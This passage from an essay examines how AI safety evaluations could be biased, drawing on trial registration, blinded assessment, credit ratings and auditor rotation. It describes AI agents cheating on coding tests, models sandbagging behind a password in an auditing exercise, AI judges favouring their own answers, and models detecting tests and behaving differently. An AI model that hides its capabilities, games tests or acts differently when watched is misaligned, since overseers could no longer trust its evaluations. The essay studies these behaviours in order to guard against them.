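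Vaid had predicted that acceptance would drive the copying. It did, but many agents also copied cheats that carried the label "rejected". Vaid reported this as well, along with results that showed no spread at all, such as a second problem on which all 3,055 agents followed the rules. (An academic has no launch date to meet, of course, so the experiments prove that registration is possible, not that a company would find it convenient.)

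The experiments also show why a registered plan needs to be detailed. When agents were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 when that sentence was left out of the instructions. A company that registered only "we will measure how often the model cheats" could get either figure.

The table lists what a plan for a safety evaluation could fix, with invented examples.

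| What the plan fixes | Example | What the company could otherwise do |
|---|---|---|
| Models | The release candidate and every version tested in the past month | Publish the luckiest version |
| Main measure | Share of 2,000 unseen harmful requests that the model refuses | Pick one success out of ten measures |
| Comparison | The previous model with its current safeguards | Choose an easy rival |
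| Set-up and effort | Exact instructions, tools and 200 hours of elicitation | Get a low capability score by trying less |
| Stopping rule | End after 10,000 runs | Stop when the score looks good |
| Unclear results | Count missing answers as failures, and follow up with everyone or no one | Settle each doubt in the model's favour |
| Publication | All results within 30 days of release | Leave out the bad ones |

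Publishing the requests would spoil the test, and some tests contain dangerous information. A company could instead give the full plan to an outside organisation in confidence and publish a dated summary. That organisation would need to compare the plan with the final report, since medical journals missed most of the discrepancies even though the registries were public.

Red teams can reasonably object that a plan can't list the weaknesses they look for, because nobody has thought of them yet. A team that had to stick to a plan might miss a new kind of failure, like those OpenAI's staff encountered when they began using its long-task model.

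A registered plan still leaves room to explore. Medical researchers may measure something new halfway through a trial, as long as they say so. Goldacre and colleagues added two outcomes to their own study after it had begun, and declared both. A red team could likewise follow any lead and label the result exploratory.

The label would rarely weaken a warning, because if a red team can repeatedly get a model to do something dangerous, the model is capable of it, whether or not anybody planned the test. But the value of a clean report depends on how many people looked, for how long, with what skills and with how much access to the model. A company can register all of that without planning the individual attacks in advance.

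## Blinded judges in drug trials and AI audits

Even if a company registers a safety test in detail, it may still need someone to decide whether each answer was harmful. A grader who knows which answers came from the new model, and hopes it will do well, may judge the doubtful ones in its favour. Blinding hides from graders which model produced each answer. Medical researchers have measured how much difference blinding makes, and AI researchers have begun to try it.

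### Three groups to blind

Blinding in a drug trial can apply to the assessors who judge how patients are doing, the doctors and nurses who run the trial, and the patients. An assessor who knows who received the drug may score those patients generously, and a doctor who knows may give them extra care. Patients who know they received it may expect to feel better and say that they do.

In an AI evaluation, the graders correspond to the assessors. The staff who set up the tests and do the elicitation correspond to the doctors, since their effort affects the result before anyone grades it. The model corresponds to the patient, and it may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

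### The same patients, judged twice

Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2013), in *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes*, looked for trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors had rated the same outcome on the same scale. Sixteen trials, with 2,854 patients, had usable data. The blinded assessors found an average benefit of 0.34 standard deviations, and the unblinded ones found a benefit 0.23 larger, an exaggeration of 68%.

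The largest gap came from a trial of two wrinkle fillers. Three investigators who looked at photographs, without knowing which filler each patient had received, rated the new one better by 0.47 standard deviations. The investigators who had given the treatment inspected the patients in person and rated it better by 1.57.

The same research group also reviewed yes-or-no outcomes and outcomes measured as the time until an event. A 2016 review, *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, presents the three results together.

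| Type of subjective outcome | Average exaggeration by unblinded assessors | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no (odds ratio) | 36% | 4% to 57% |
| Rating scale (effect size) | 68% | 14% to 230% |
| Time until an event (hazard ratio) | 27% | 7% to 43% |

The percentages refer to different measures, so rating scales are not necessarily the most prone to bias. To illustrate the 36% figure, suppose that 50 of 100 untreated patients do badly and that blinded assessors find an odds ratio of 0.7, which means about 41 of 100 treated patients do badly. Unblinded assessors would typically find an odds ratio of 0.45, or about 31 of 100, so the apparent benefit roughly doubles, from 9 patients to 19.

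These comparisons are strong evidence because the blinded and unblinded assessors judge the same patients in the same trial. Differences in dose, illness or general care can't explain the gap between their ratings, as they might if the assessors worked in separate trials.

These comparisons are imperfect because blinded assessors often worked from photographs or videos while the unblinded ones saw the patient, and a photograph may fail to capture a real improvement. The gap was only 0.09 standard deviations, which could have been chance, in the six rating-scale trials where both used the same procedure, and 0.30 in the other ten. The margins of error for those two figures overlap, so the difference between them could also be chance.

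Bias should be greatest for subjective outcomes, because an assessor's hopes can affect a result only where it depends on the assessor's judgment. Recording whether a patient has died, for example, leaves no room for leniency. The average gap was 0.29 standard deviations in the 13 trials with clearly subjective outcomes and 0.04 in the three with moderately subjective outcomes, but three trials are too few to confirm the pattern.

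The wrinkle trial used a scale on which assessors normally agree closely, but agreement doesn't protect against bias, because people who hope for the same result can agree and all be wrong. If an AI company's graders all know which model is new, a high rate of agreement between them doesn't show that they are unbiased.

A bias of this size also matters more when the real difference is small. Hróbjartsson and colleagues point out that a bias of 0.23 standard deviations inflates a large effect of 0.8 by 29% but more than doubles a small effect of 0.2. A new version of an AI model may be only slightly safer than the last, and a grader's hopes could distort the results most when the difference is that small.

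Some unblinded assessors may overcorrect and favour the control group, so the average bias understates how biased individual assessors are. An evaluator who joined an AI company out of fear of AI could similarly be biased against the model, and blinding would protect the result from that too.

### Later studies found less

Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, compared trials that used blinding with other trials of the same question. Across 1,153 trials, they found no average effect from blinding patients, healthcare providers or assessors. When assessors judged subjective outcomes, the odds ratios in unblinded and blinded trials differed by about 1%, in the opposite direction to the expected bias. The result surprised them, and they still recommend blinding.

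Comparing trials that blinded their assessors with trials that didn't can overstate or understate the effect of blinding. Trials with blinded assessors also tend to be more careful in other ways, which should make blinding look more important than it is. But trials run under everyday conditions may skip blinding and also find smaller benefits, because their patients are more varied and take their medicine less reliably, and this could hide a real bias from unblinded assessors. In some blinded trials, assessors may also have learned which treatment patients were getting.

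The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. The 36% figure is compatible with a true exaggeration as low as 4%, and the estimate from Moustgaard and colleagues is compatible with one as high as 14%, so any value from 4% to 14% fits both. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, reviewed 47 studies of blinding and found an exaggeration of 14% when they pooled the within-trial comparisons for yes-or-no outcomes. That is probably a better guide to an ordinary trial than 36%, although an assessor with a strong preference and a vague scale could exaggerate by much more.

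Harmful side effects are the closest thing in medicine to what AI safety evaluators look for. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* found that blinding the assessors of these harms made no difference across 858 trials. But when the researchers left out trials with no recorded harms, the odds ratio for harm was 32% lower in trials that had not blinded healthcare providers, and 36% lower in trials that had not blinded participants. These too are comparisons between different trials, but if the pattern is real, bias enters mostly before the assessor sees anything, when a doctor decides whether to ask about a symptom or a patient decides whether to mention it. An AI company that blinded only its graders would miss the equivalent stage, when staff decide how hard to look for problems.

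The evidence on the other two groups is mixed. *Influence of blinding on treatment effect size estimate in randomized controlled trials*, a study of oral health trials, found that blinding the principal investigator did not significantly change the measured benefit. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* reports that patients who knew their treatment exaggerated its benefit by 0.56 standard deviations, but that figure comes from only 12 trials, and the bias was clearest in alternative medicine.

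### Finding a flaw that somebody planted

Blinding can make an evaluator fairer, but a fair evaluator may still miss most problems. To measure how many, organisers can plant a flaw in a model and ask evaluators to search for it without telling them what it is or whether there is one. The share of planted flaws that the evaluators find is a direct estimate of how often they find a problem that exists, which is one part of the reporting rate, *r*.

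In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran such an exercise with staff from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI, and Anthropic. A model sandbags when it hides how capable it is during a test, which could make a dangerous model look safe.

A red team of three or four people trained five models. Two sandbagged, scoring below their real ability unless the prompt contained a password. The password let the organisers prove that the ability was still there. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team gave them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the investigators.

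A second team of three or four people then had to identify the sandbaggers without knowing how the models had been trained. A referee enforced the rules and judged the answers. The team had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, vary the instructions and use probes to look for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. They identified one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three sound models.

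The auditors then received another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They caught the sandbagger they had missed before, but still classified only two of the five models correctly, the same score they would have got by calling every model a sandbagger.

The sound models were an important addition because, without them, an evaluator who suspects every model appears to do an excellent job. The earlier blinded exercise that inspired this one, run in 2025 by Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues, did not let its red team build sound models to provoke false alarms.

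False alarms also give executives an excuse to ignore warnings. If 200 of 1,000 models have a serious problem, and an evaluator catches 90% of them but also flags half of the sound ones, only 180 of its 580 alarms (31%) are correct. An executive who wants to launch can then dismiss any particular alarm as probably false.

After the exercise, both teams tried other methods knowing which models were sandbagging, and several looked promising. Taylor and colleagues warn that these results are not strong evidence that the investigators could have won using those methods. People who know the answer can keep adjusting a method until it gives that answer, but blinded investigators would not know when to stop.

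Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored both sandbagging models to full performance. It sometimes improved the models that weren't sandbagging too, so it isn't a reliable way to detect sandbagging. That doesn't matter if a company only wants to know what a model can do, and the researchers recommend that developers use this kind of training for elicitation. If a company applied it to every model, nobody would have to decide which ones looked suspicious enough to need it, so a conflict of interest couldn't influence that decision.

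Ten models, including five easier ones from a practice round, and one team of investigators are too few to estimate a reporting rate. To be 95% confident that its evaluators catch more than 90% of planted flaws, a company would need them to catch 29 in a row, because evaluators who catch exactly 90% would do that less than 5% of the time (0.9 to the power of 29). If they missed one, the company would need a longer series to be equally confident. Few companies could spend 240 hours on each of 29 investigations, though planting smaller flaws in routine tests would take less time.

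Planted flaws may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones. The researchers think password-locked models may be unusually easy to restore to full performance. But these models learned to underperform through direct training, so they had no written plans for investigators to read. Investigators who know they are in an exercise may also search harder than they would in the week before a launch. The fairest test would be to occasionally plant a flaw in ordinary work without warning.

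A company that plants flaws for its own evaluators to find can choose easy ones, and the evaluators will then have an impressive record. A third-party evaluator could choose the flaws instead.

### AI models that judge their own work

Companies often have AI models grade the output of other models, or of the same model. This also happens in safety work. For example, METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to read records of the Hugging Face incident, in which Sol had taken part.

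An AI judge has no financial stake in the result, but it may still favour its own output. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, report that advanced models can pick out their own answers even without labels, and tend to prefer them. Replacing a few words with synonyms reduced the preference, but it returned when the researchers removed more of the differences in style. They attribute this to models recognising their own work in several ways, some based on meaning rather than wording.

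Part of the apparent favouritism may be ordinary error. A model that gets a maths problem wrong may repeat the mistake when judging, and so choose its own wrong answer over a correct one. It would choose the same wrong answer if another model had written it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrects its measure of self-preference for this error. On one set of maths problems, the correction cut the measured preference of five models by at least 59%. Three of the five still had a statistically significant preference for their own answers.

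*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) separates the effect of labels from the effect of style. The researchers designed a narrative-selection task that left judges no style to recognise. Even without labels, most judges scored their own selections higher, but this preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge. When the researchers added labels, some of them false, the most common pattern was for judges to raise their scores for anything labelled as their own and lower them for anything labelled as another model's. Labels also affected scores for research proposals, though not always in the same direction.

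Hiding the label that shows which model wrote an answer is worth doing and takes little effort. Disguising the answer's style helps less reliably. Neither step corrects a mistake that the judge shares with the model it grades. If a company uses one model to grade its successor, and training on similar data has led both to treat a certain dangerous answer as harmless, the judge will pass that answer with or without the label. A judge from another developer or a human grader might catch the mistake. The company could also plant answers it knows to be dangerous among the real ones and count how many the judge passes.

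### How a lab could blind its evaluators

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new model refuses harmful requests more often than the old one. One employee, who has no other part in the evaluation, gives each model a code and keeps the key. Software collects answers from both models and from one with a planted flaw, removes the models' names and shuffles the answers. Graders mark each answer without knowing the release date or the score the new model needs. The employee reveals the key only after the graders have submitted their final marks.

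Hiding the required score from graders matters most when a result is close. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.612 on tests with a cut-off of 0.6. If a score like that came from people marking 500 answers, changing seven marks would take it below the cut-off. A grader who knew the running total and the cut-off could do that by being slightly strict about a few doubtful answers, while one who saw only individual answers would not know whether to be stricter or more lenient.

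Anthropic could also have partly blinded its staff survey by giving the interviewer all 16 names but none of the answers. The interviewer could not then have followed up only with the people who had given worrying answers.

The material graders read must also be free of bias. *Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible* gives the example of a blinded committee that decides whether a patient had a side effect, based on a summary written by a researcher who knows which treatment the patient received. The researcher can understate the symptoms without the committee knowing. An AI company would have the same problem if its launch team chose which transcripts the graders saw. A random sample of transcripts avoids this, provided the dangerous behaviour is common enough to appear in the sample.

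Graders who use a company's models every day may recognise them from their style, even when codes replace the models' names. The company can check by asking graders to guess which model wrote each answer. With two models and 100 answers, a grader guessing at random would usually get between 40 and 60 right, so one who gets 75 right is not really blind. Outside graders with less experience of the models would guess less accurately, but they might also understand the answers less well.

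Blinding the model is harder than blinding the graders. Taylor and colleagues cite evidence that the most advanced models can sometimes detect when they are being tested and behave differently. A company can make its tests more like ordinary use, but it can't be sure that the model won't detect them, and a model that does can mislead graders whether or not they are blinded.

Blinding would help most during elicitation, the work of getting a model's best performance, but it is also least practical there. Staff who didn't know whether a low score would please their managers would have less reason to stop early. But elicitation can take weeks of work with a particular model, and nobody can do that without learning which model it is. It would also help to register the number of hours in advance and have a second team try to beat the first team's score.

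Deep investigations also need context. The investigators in the sandbagging exercise could not have known that the double negatives were harmless. Anyone who had helped train the models could have told them quickly, but could also have talked them out of a correct suspicion. To get some of the benefits of both blinding and context, a company could have investigators record a verdict before they speak to the people who built the model and another afterwards, then publish both together with the reasons for any change.

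## Credit ratings, analysts' careers and rotation

Credit rating agencies such as Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch judge how likely borrowers are to repay. Unlike someone grading an AI model's answers, who can work without knowing which model wrote them, a credit analyst has to know which company is being rated, because the work involves meeting its managers and the company usually pays for the rating. S&P's grades run from AAA down to D in steps called notches, so BBB+ is one notch above BBB.

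Credit ratings are public, the reports usually name the analyst, and later defaults provide a rough check on the analyst's judgement. Economists can therefore measure how much fees or career incentives influence ratings, but nobody has yet measured this for AI evaluators.

### How an issuer shops for a rating

Under the issuer-pays model, the company that issues a bond chooses and pays the agency that rates it, while investors rely on the rating. This can inflate ratings in two ways. An agency may be generous to keep a client, which researchers call catering, or the issuer may approach several agencies and hire the one that offers the best rating, which is called rating shopping. Herpfer and Maturana point out in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* that shopping inflates ratings even if no agency gives in to pressure, because agencies make honest mistakes and the issuer picks the most favourable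 rating.

Suppose three agencies rate the same bond honestly, and each is right on average, with errors that have a standard deviation of one notch. The highest of the three ratings will still be about 0.85 notches too generous on average. With two agencies, the figure is 0.56. Real agencies disagree often enough for this to matter. Fracassi, Petry and Tate (2016), in *Does rating analyst subjectivity affect corporate debt pricing?*, studied ratings of 1,721 firms between 2000 and 2011. When they had ratings from more than one agency for the same firm, these differed about half the time, by an average of 1.28 notches.

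Requiring issuers to disclose every agency they had approached would expose shopping but do nothing about catering. An AI company could also shop, by asking three outside evaluators for a preliminary view and commissioning a public report only from the most reassuring one. Readers would find nothing wrong with the report, because the evaluator who wrote it would have been honest.

### Selling other services to the same client

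Agencies also sell their clients advice, such as help with managing risk or an estimate of how a merger would affect a rating. A 2010 change in Indian law made agencies there disclose what each issuer paid them for such services. *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest* (Baghai and Becker, 2018) used these disclosures to compare two agencies' ratings of the same firm in the same year, when only one of them had sold the firm other services.

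The agency with the extra business rated the firm about 0.3 notches higher on average. Firms that paid more tended to get higher ratings. The effect was particularly large near important cut-offs such as BBB-, the lowest rating at which Indian mutual funds may buy a company's debt.

The higher ratings were probably undeserved. Firms that bought other services defaulted more often within a year than other firms with the same rating, and the default rate rose with the amount paid. This is evidence against the innocent explanation that the advice made these firms safer or helped the agency to see their strengths.

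It is less clear whether the consulting work or the generous ratings came first, since a firm might give its consulting work to whichever agency already rates it most generously. That would still be a problem, because agencies would learn that generosity wins business. The result also may not apply everywhere. Baghai and Becker mention a small American study that found no significant link between fees and ratings, though its margins of error were wide.

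The ratings still differed even though the Indian agencies had firewalls, with separate subsidiaries selling the other services, and S&P, Moody's and Fitch held majority stakes in the largest agencies. A firewall can keep an analyst away from the sales staff, but the analyst and the analyst's manager may still know that the client is valuable.

Advising a client on its future rating creates a more direct problem. In 2001 Fitch's chief executive, Robin Monro-Davies, explained why the agency had not offered this service, which it introduced the following year. If an agency guarantees a company a triple-A, he said, "it becomes more difficult to change your mind afterwards".

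An outside AI evaluator that helps a company design its safeguards and later tests them would be in a similar position, since a bad result would also reflect badly on its advice. Consultancies with an AI evaluation practice, such as Accenture, could have the same problem as the Indian agencies if they sell other work to the companies they evaluate. A published list of everything an evaluator receives from a company, including free use of its models, would at least let readers take these ties into account.

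### When a downgrade costs the client money

Some corporate loans carry an interest rate that rises when the borrower's credit rating falls. In 2005, Disney arranged to borrow up to $2.25 billion on such terms. A downgrade from A to A- would have cost Disney about $225,000 a year if it had borrowed the full amount. Herpfer and Maturana studied a $900 billion market in these loans, in which the median downgrade would have cost the borrower $520,000 a year.

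Agencies were less likely to make a downgrade the more it would cost the client. An increase of one standard deviation in that cost cut the chance of a downgrade in a given quarter by 26%, from roughly 2.6% to 1.9%. Agencies also took longer to make the expensive downgrades they did make. They were most reluctant when their own rating determined the interest rate, especially if the client was likely to be profitable.

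Ratings shopping can't easily explain this, because Herpfer and Maturana compared downgrades of the same borrower at different times, after it had chosen its agency. The pattern also held when commodity prices collapsed and the affected firms could hardly hide their difficulties, which makes it less likely that borrowers with more to lose were just better at hiding bad news. Herpfer and Maturana concede that any one of their tests could have another explanation, but they doubt that a single alternative would fit them all.

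Punishing the rating agencies does not seem to have helped. S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion in 2015 to settle a US government lawsuit over its ratings before the financial crisis, and Moody's later settled a similar case. Both agencies promised to protect the quality of their ratings. Herpfer and Maturana found no sign that agencies became more willing to make costly downgrades afterwards.

The banks that made the loans apparently understood the problem, since the spread they charged over the benchmark rate was about 6% larger when the cost of a downgrade was one standard deviation higher. They were also more likely to sell these loans, and sold them faster. A year after a loan began, the extra return investors demanded for the risk had shrunk considerably. The conflict of interest therefore probably did the most harm to the investors who knew least about it.

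AI evaluators face a comparable decision after release, when new evidence suggests that a model is more dangerous than they had thought. Reclassifying the model as above a capability threshold could force the company to add safeguards or withdraw it, and either step costs much more once customers depend on the model. A company that checks for bias only before launch could miss evaluators who are slow to change a published verdict.

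### Mortgage securities before 2008

The best-known failures involved structured finance, in which banks bundle mortgages or other debts and sell claims on the payments in layers called tranches. Rating these products was Moody's largest source of revenue from 2000 to 2008. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* reports that Cornaggia and co-authors compared Moody's ratings of different kinds of bond between 1980 and 2010. Structured products defaulted unusually often at every rating level, while public-sector bonds, which brought Moody's the least money, defaulted much less.

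That is consistent with Moody's rating most generously where it earned the most. But structured products were also newer and more complicated, and many depended on the same housing market, so honest analysts could have made the same mistakes.

Another study, quoted by Mandel (2020), in *Credit Rating Agencies*, is more informative because it looks only at mortgage-backed securities. Below the AAA level, tranches with one rating lost much more money than tranches with several. This is what shopping would produce, since an issuer who has found one generous agency has little reason to publish a second opinion. (Issuers may also have sought fewer ratings for tranches that were worse in ways the agencies couldn't see.)

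### Whom Moody's promotes

An analyst doesn't receive the client's fee, so the agency's interest can influence the analyst only through pay, promotion or the threat of dismissal. In-house AI evaluators are in much the same position. In *Analyst Promotions within Credit Rating Agencies*, Kisgen, Nickerson and colleagues (2018) followed the careers of 177 Moody's analysts who rated corporate debt between 2002 and 2011. They inferred promotions from changes in the job titles on rating reports, and used LinkedIn to separate analysts who had left for better jobs from those who had probably done badly.

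Moody's rewarded analysts for accuracy. Kisgen and colleagues counted analysts as more accurate if, for example, S&P later moved its ratings towards theirs. An analyst who was one standard deviation more accurate was 35% to 66% more likely to have a good career outcome, such as a promotion.

But Moody's also appeared to penalise pessimism. Analysts who scored one standard deviation higher on a measure of pessimism were about 30% less likely to do well. The measure combined how often they downgraded a firm when S&P didn't with how often they rated firms lower than a statistical model predicted. The penalty remained after Kisgen and colleagues controlled for accuracy. Optimists gained no clear advantage, so ambitious analysts had a reason to avoid harsh ratings but little reason to give especially generous ones.

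If a firm's share price falls sharply when an analyst downgrades it, the analyst has probably told investors something important that they didn't know. Yet analysts whose downgrades caused the largest falls were 36% to 53% less likely to have a good outcome the following year, possibly because Moody's preferred bad news to come out gradually.

A firm that Moody's had downgraded was also about 50% more likely to have a new analyst the next year, even excluding cases in which the old one had left the agency. The replacements were no more lenient, so the firms may have gained little from the change, but it could still have discouraged other analysts from downgrading firms. According to RTTNews, the Wall Street Journal reported that Fitch and S&P had replaced some analysts at the request of bankers or bond issuers. A Moody's spokesman said of his own agency, "Wall Street is not switching our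 analysts."

These findings come from one agency, and Moody's may have valued qualities that the researchers couldn't observe. A pessimistic analyst might also have been a difficult colleague. But Moody's rewarded accuracy, and its analysts still had a reason to hold back bad news, which suggests that rewarding accuracy may not be enough to resolve an organisation's conflict of interest.

An AI company could check its own record by having evaluators write down predictions about each model, comparing them with what happened after release, and seeing who was promoted. A company with a dozen evaluators would need many years to distinguish a pattern from chance. An outside body that collected the same data from several companies could find a pattern sooner.

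### Analysts who leave for a client

Analysts may also hope to work for the companies they rate. Between January 2006 and late 2011, 82 analysts at Moody's, 24 at Fitch and 23 at S&P left for companies they had helped rate, according to The New Republic's *Why Credit Rating Agencies Go Easy*. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared such analysts' ratings with those of other agencies. Before they moved, the analysts had inflated their future employers' ratings but not those of other firms.

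In *The Job Rating Game*, Kempf (2019) reached a more favourable conclusion about job moves in general. She linked 245 Moody's analysts to 24,406 ratings of structured products issued between 2000 and 2009, and measured accuracy by how far a separate team at Moody's later corrected each rating. A check based on actual losses gave similar results. About 27% of the analysts later joined a prestigious investment bank, including 13% who joined a bank whose deals they had personally rated.

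Banks preferred to hire accurate analysts. An analyst who was one standard deviation more accurate was 78% more likely than average to move to one of these banks (about 12.5% in a given period, compared with 7%). The prospect of such a job also seems to have made analysts work harder. When demand for bankers or the departure of colleagues raised analysts' chances of being hired by one standard deviation, their accuracy improved by an estimated 38% to 44%.

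Being generous to everyone did not improve an analyst's job prospects, but being generous to a particular bank made a job there more likely. In an earlier version of the paper, Kempf (2017) argues that this explains why studies of job moves disagree. Studies that look only at people who join a firm they recently assessed tend to find favouritism, while studies of all moves into an industry tend to find that the industry rewards skill. Both effects can exist at once, since an analyst may be rigorous with most banks and lenient with one.

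A ban on joining any bank would therefore remove a useful incentive along with the harmful one. Kempf thinks a narrower ban on joining firms the analyst recently rated would do less damage. This is harder to arrange for AI because there are few leading companies, and an experienced outside evaluator may have worked with most of them. Even a narrow ban could then rule out nearly every company that would want to hire the evaluator, and might discourage skilled people from becoming evaluators.

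The career incentive to be accurate may also be weaker in AI. A bank can compare an analyst's old ratings with how the securities performed. If an AI evaluator judges the risk of a catastrophe to be low and none occurs, a future employer learns very little about the evaluator's accuracy.

### The case for issuer-pays

Issuers can give an agency information that the public doesn't have. American rules against sharing private information with selected outsiders exempted rating agencies until 2010. Because the issuer pays, the agency can also publish the rating for free, so anybody can criticise it. Mandel argues that this scrutiny, together with published methods, gives agencies a strong reason to protect their reputation. He also notes that most investors want ratings from more than one agency, which limits issuers' shopping for a favourable rating.

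Mandel points out that even among the mortgage securities and related products that Moody's and S&P rated in 2006, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over the next ten years, so the ratings still helped investors tell safer products from riskier ones. But ratings can be in the right order and still all be too high. If a safety evaluator ranks five models correctly but understates the danger of each by the same amount, the ranking helps a customer choosing among them but not someone deciding whether any of them should be on sale.

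Making investors pay for ratings doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because investors also want particular ratings. American insurers must hold more capital against bonds with low ratings, so insurers that want the higher returns on risky bonds would like those bonds to be rated well. In *Conflict of Interest in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, Fazeli found that among bonds rated by both Moody's and Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, Egan-Jones gave better ratings to those with higher returns. The difference was larger where a better rating would reduce the capital an insurer had to hold.

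The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, penalised the rating agency Egan-Jones in 2013 for falsely stating that it didn't know whether its subscribers stood to gain or lose from a rise in particular securities. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* describes an experiment on how such knowledge can influence a rating. Business students gave a company a higher rating when an important client would profit from a rise in its securities, and a lower one when the client had bet against them. The bias was smaller when the company's other investors were sophisticated. The students were not professional analysts, and their careers didn't depend on the ratings they gave.

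Investor-paid ratings still have advantages. Kisgen and colleagues cite evidence that they warn of defaults sooner. The choice of payer affects the direction of the bias as well as its size, and an AI evaluator paid by customers would have a similar problem. A hospital that had already built a model into its records system might be almost as unhappy as the developer to learn that the model was unsafe. (Mandel also doubts a proposal to assign raters at random, an idea that researchers have tested on environmental auditors.)

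### Loan officers who expected a successor

Rotation changes who makes the judgement but not who pays for it. The most detailed evidence comes from a large multinational bank in Argentina, where each loan officer recommended how much to lend to a firm, managed the relationship and gave the firm a monthly risk rating from 1 (safest) to 5. An officer who downgraded a firm was also admitting that a loan in their care had gone badly. AI staff who help make a model safer and then report on its safety also judge their own work.

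The bank recommended that officers hand over a firm after three years. In *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008) compared the officers' ratings with those that other banks gave the same firms. Over the first two years of a relationship, the officers became more optimistic and their ratings became worse at predicting default. After adjusting for the other banks' ratings, firms rated 2 were no more likely to default than firms rated 1 at the end of the second year, but 28 percentage points more likely at the end of the third, when a handover was approaching.

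A computer also rated the firms from their accounts and repayment history, and its ratings had no such pattern, so the firms themselves had not become easier to judge. Officers became more candid even about firms that the bank did not reassign in the end, which means much of the benefit came from the expectation of a successor.

The effects on officers' careers may explain this. Officers who downgraded a firm in the third year had 15% fewer firms to manage afterwards, but new officers who did so within the first six months suffered no penalty, so they had no reason to hide the problem. If a successor exposed bad news, the previous officer's career suffered two to four times as much as it would have if that officer had reported it.

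These figures give a rough idea of how likely exposure must be before honesty pays. If reporting a problem costs an officer *c*, and having it exposed later costs *k* × *c*, the officer does better to report it when the chance of exposure is greater than

1 / *k*.

With *k* between 2 and 4, that chance is between 50% and 25%. (This ignores the possibility that the firm recovers before anyone looks, which makes hiding the problem more attractive.)

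Rotation worked here even though all the officers were employees of the same bank, so it doesn't necessarily require outsiders. But the bank lost money when it lent to firms that couldn't repay, so its managers had a strong reason to want the truth. An AI company's managers also want to know about dangers, but they may benefit from publishing a reassuring report. Rotation can stop evaluators from hiding problems from their managers, who could still hide them from everyone else.

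### Auditors, analysts and restaurant inspectors

Chinese law requires the partner in charge of a listed company's audit to hand it over after five years. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, used unusual data on audit adjustments, the corrections that auditors require before a company publishes its accounts. Adjustments were more common in the departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. The rise in the last year resembles the way the Argentine officers suddenly became more candid in their third year.

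The new partners did not reverse the previous year's adjustments, according to an account of the study by ACCA (2018), an accountants' professional body. This makes it more likely that the corrections were justified, rather than a result of new partners disagreeing with old ones.

Bandyopadhyay, Chen and Yu (2014), in *Mandatory audit partner rotation, audit market concentration, and audit quality*, studied 273 Chinese companies between 2004 and 2011 and found better audits in the three years after a change of partner. The improvement was greatest in provinces with less developed legal systems and many competing auditors. They found no improvement in provinces with more developed legal systems, so rotation may add little where other checks already work.

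Credit analysts seem to follow a similar pattern. Dinkelaker, Mattig and Morkoetter, in *A Closer Look at Credit Rating Processes*, found that large American companies were more likely to be downgraded after a new analyst took over. This may be because the new analyst took a fresh look at the company, but agencies don't time these changes at random. An agency might replace an analyst because the client is in trouble, in which case a downgrade would often have followed anyway. The Argentine evidence is stronger because the expected change was set by the calendar rather than by the firm's condition.

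The economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Jungmin Lee found that Florida restaurant inspectors who were new to a restaurant reported more violations than returning inspectors. A returning inspector may look in the same places as before, or may have come to like the owner. Part of such a gap can also arise because some inspectors are stricter than others wherever they go.

Reminders, like rotation, can make an inspector look again. Jin and Lee (2013), in *Inspection Technology, Detection and Compliance*, found that Florida inspectors detected 11% more violations when the state gave them a handheld device that reminded them of 1,000 possible ones. A checklist is much cheaper than a new inspector, but it can only remind people of faults that somebody has already thought of.

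### Europe's narrow rotation rule

After the financial crisis, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 462/2013* (2013) made rotation compulsory for agencies rating re-securitisations, which are securities built out of other structured products. An agency can rate new re-securitisations based on assets from the same originator for no more than four years. The rule doesn't cover ordinary corporate bonds or first-generation mortgage securities, so it provides little evidence about how rotation would affect most ratings.

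The rule also has an exception for originators whose products are rated by at least four agencies, each rating more than 10% of the total, according to a European Parliament summary. Competition among the agencies is supposed to make rotation less necessary. But Herpfer and Maturana cite a 2011 study in which Becker and Milbourn found that S&P's and Moody's ratings got worse when Fitch became a stronger competitor. Issuers that can choose among more agencies also have more opportunities to shop for favorable ratings.

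### What a fresh evaluator doesn't know

Rotation loses some of what the previous evaluator had learned. Fracassi and colleagues separated experience at the agency from experience with the firm by comparing analysts who rated the same firm in the same quarter. Analysts who had worked at their agency for longer were less optimistic and more accurate, but the reverse was true of those who had covered the same firm for longer. This suggests that an agency should keep its experienced analysts but move them between clients.

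The case for rotation is weaker when each client is very different from the last. Suppose an evaluator needs three months to learn a company's models and testing software. With annual rotation, the evaluator spends a quarter of each term learning. A three-year term reduces that to about 8%, but gives the evaluator much more time to grow lenient. Anthropic would also produce between six and twelve risk reports in three years, so a term that suits a bank could have one team judging several generations of models.

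Rotation in a small pool can also bring the same people back. Chinese audit partners can return to a former client after two years. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation?* reports that a partner was more likely to return if the client had faced larger adjustments just before the two years ended. Returning partners also tended to treat these clients more favourably. A client with a strict new auditor could therefore wait for the lenient one to return.

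### Rotation for AI evaluators

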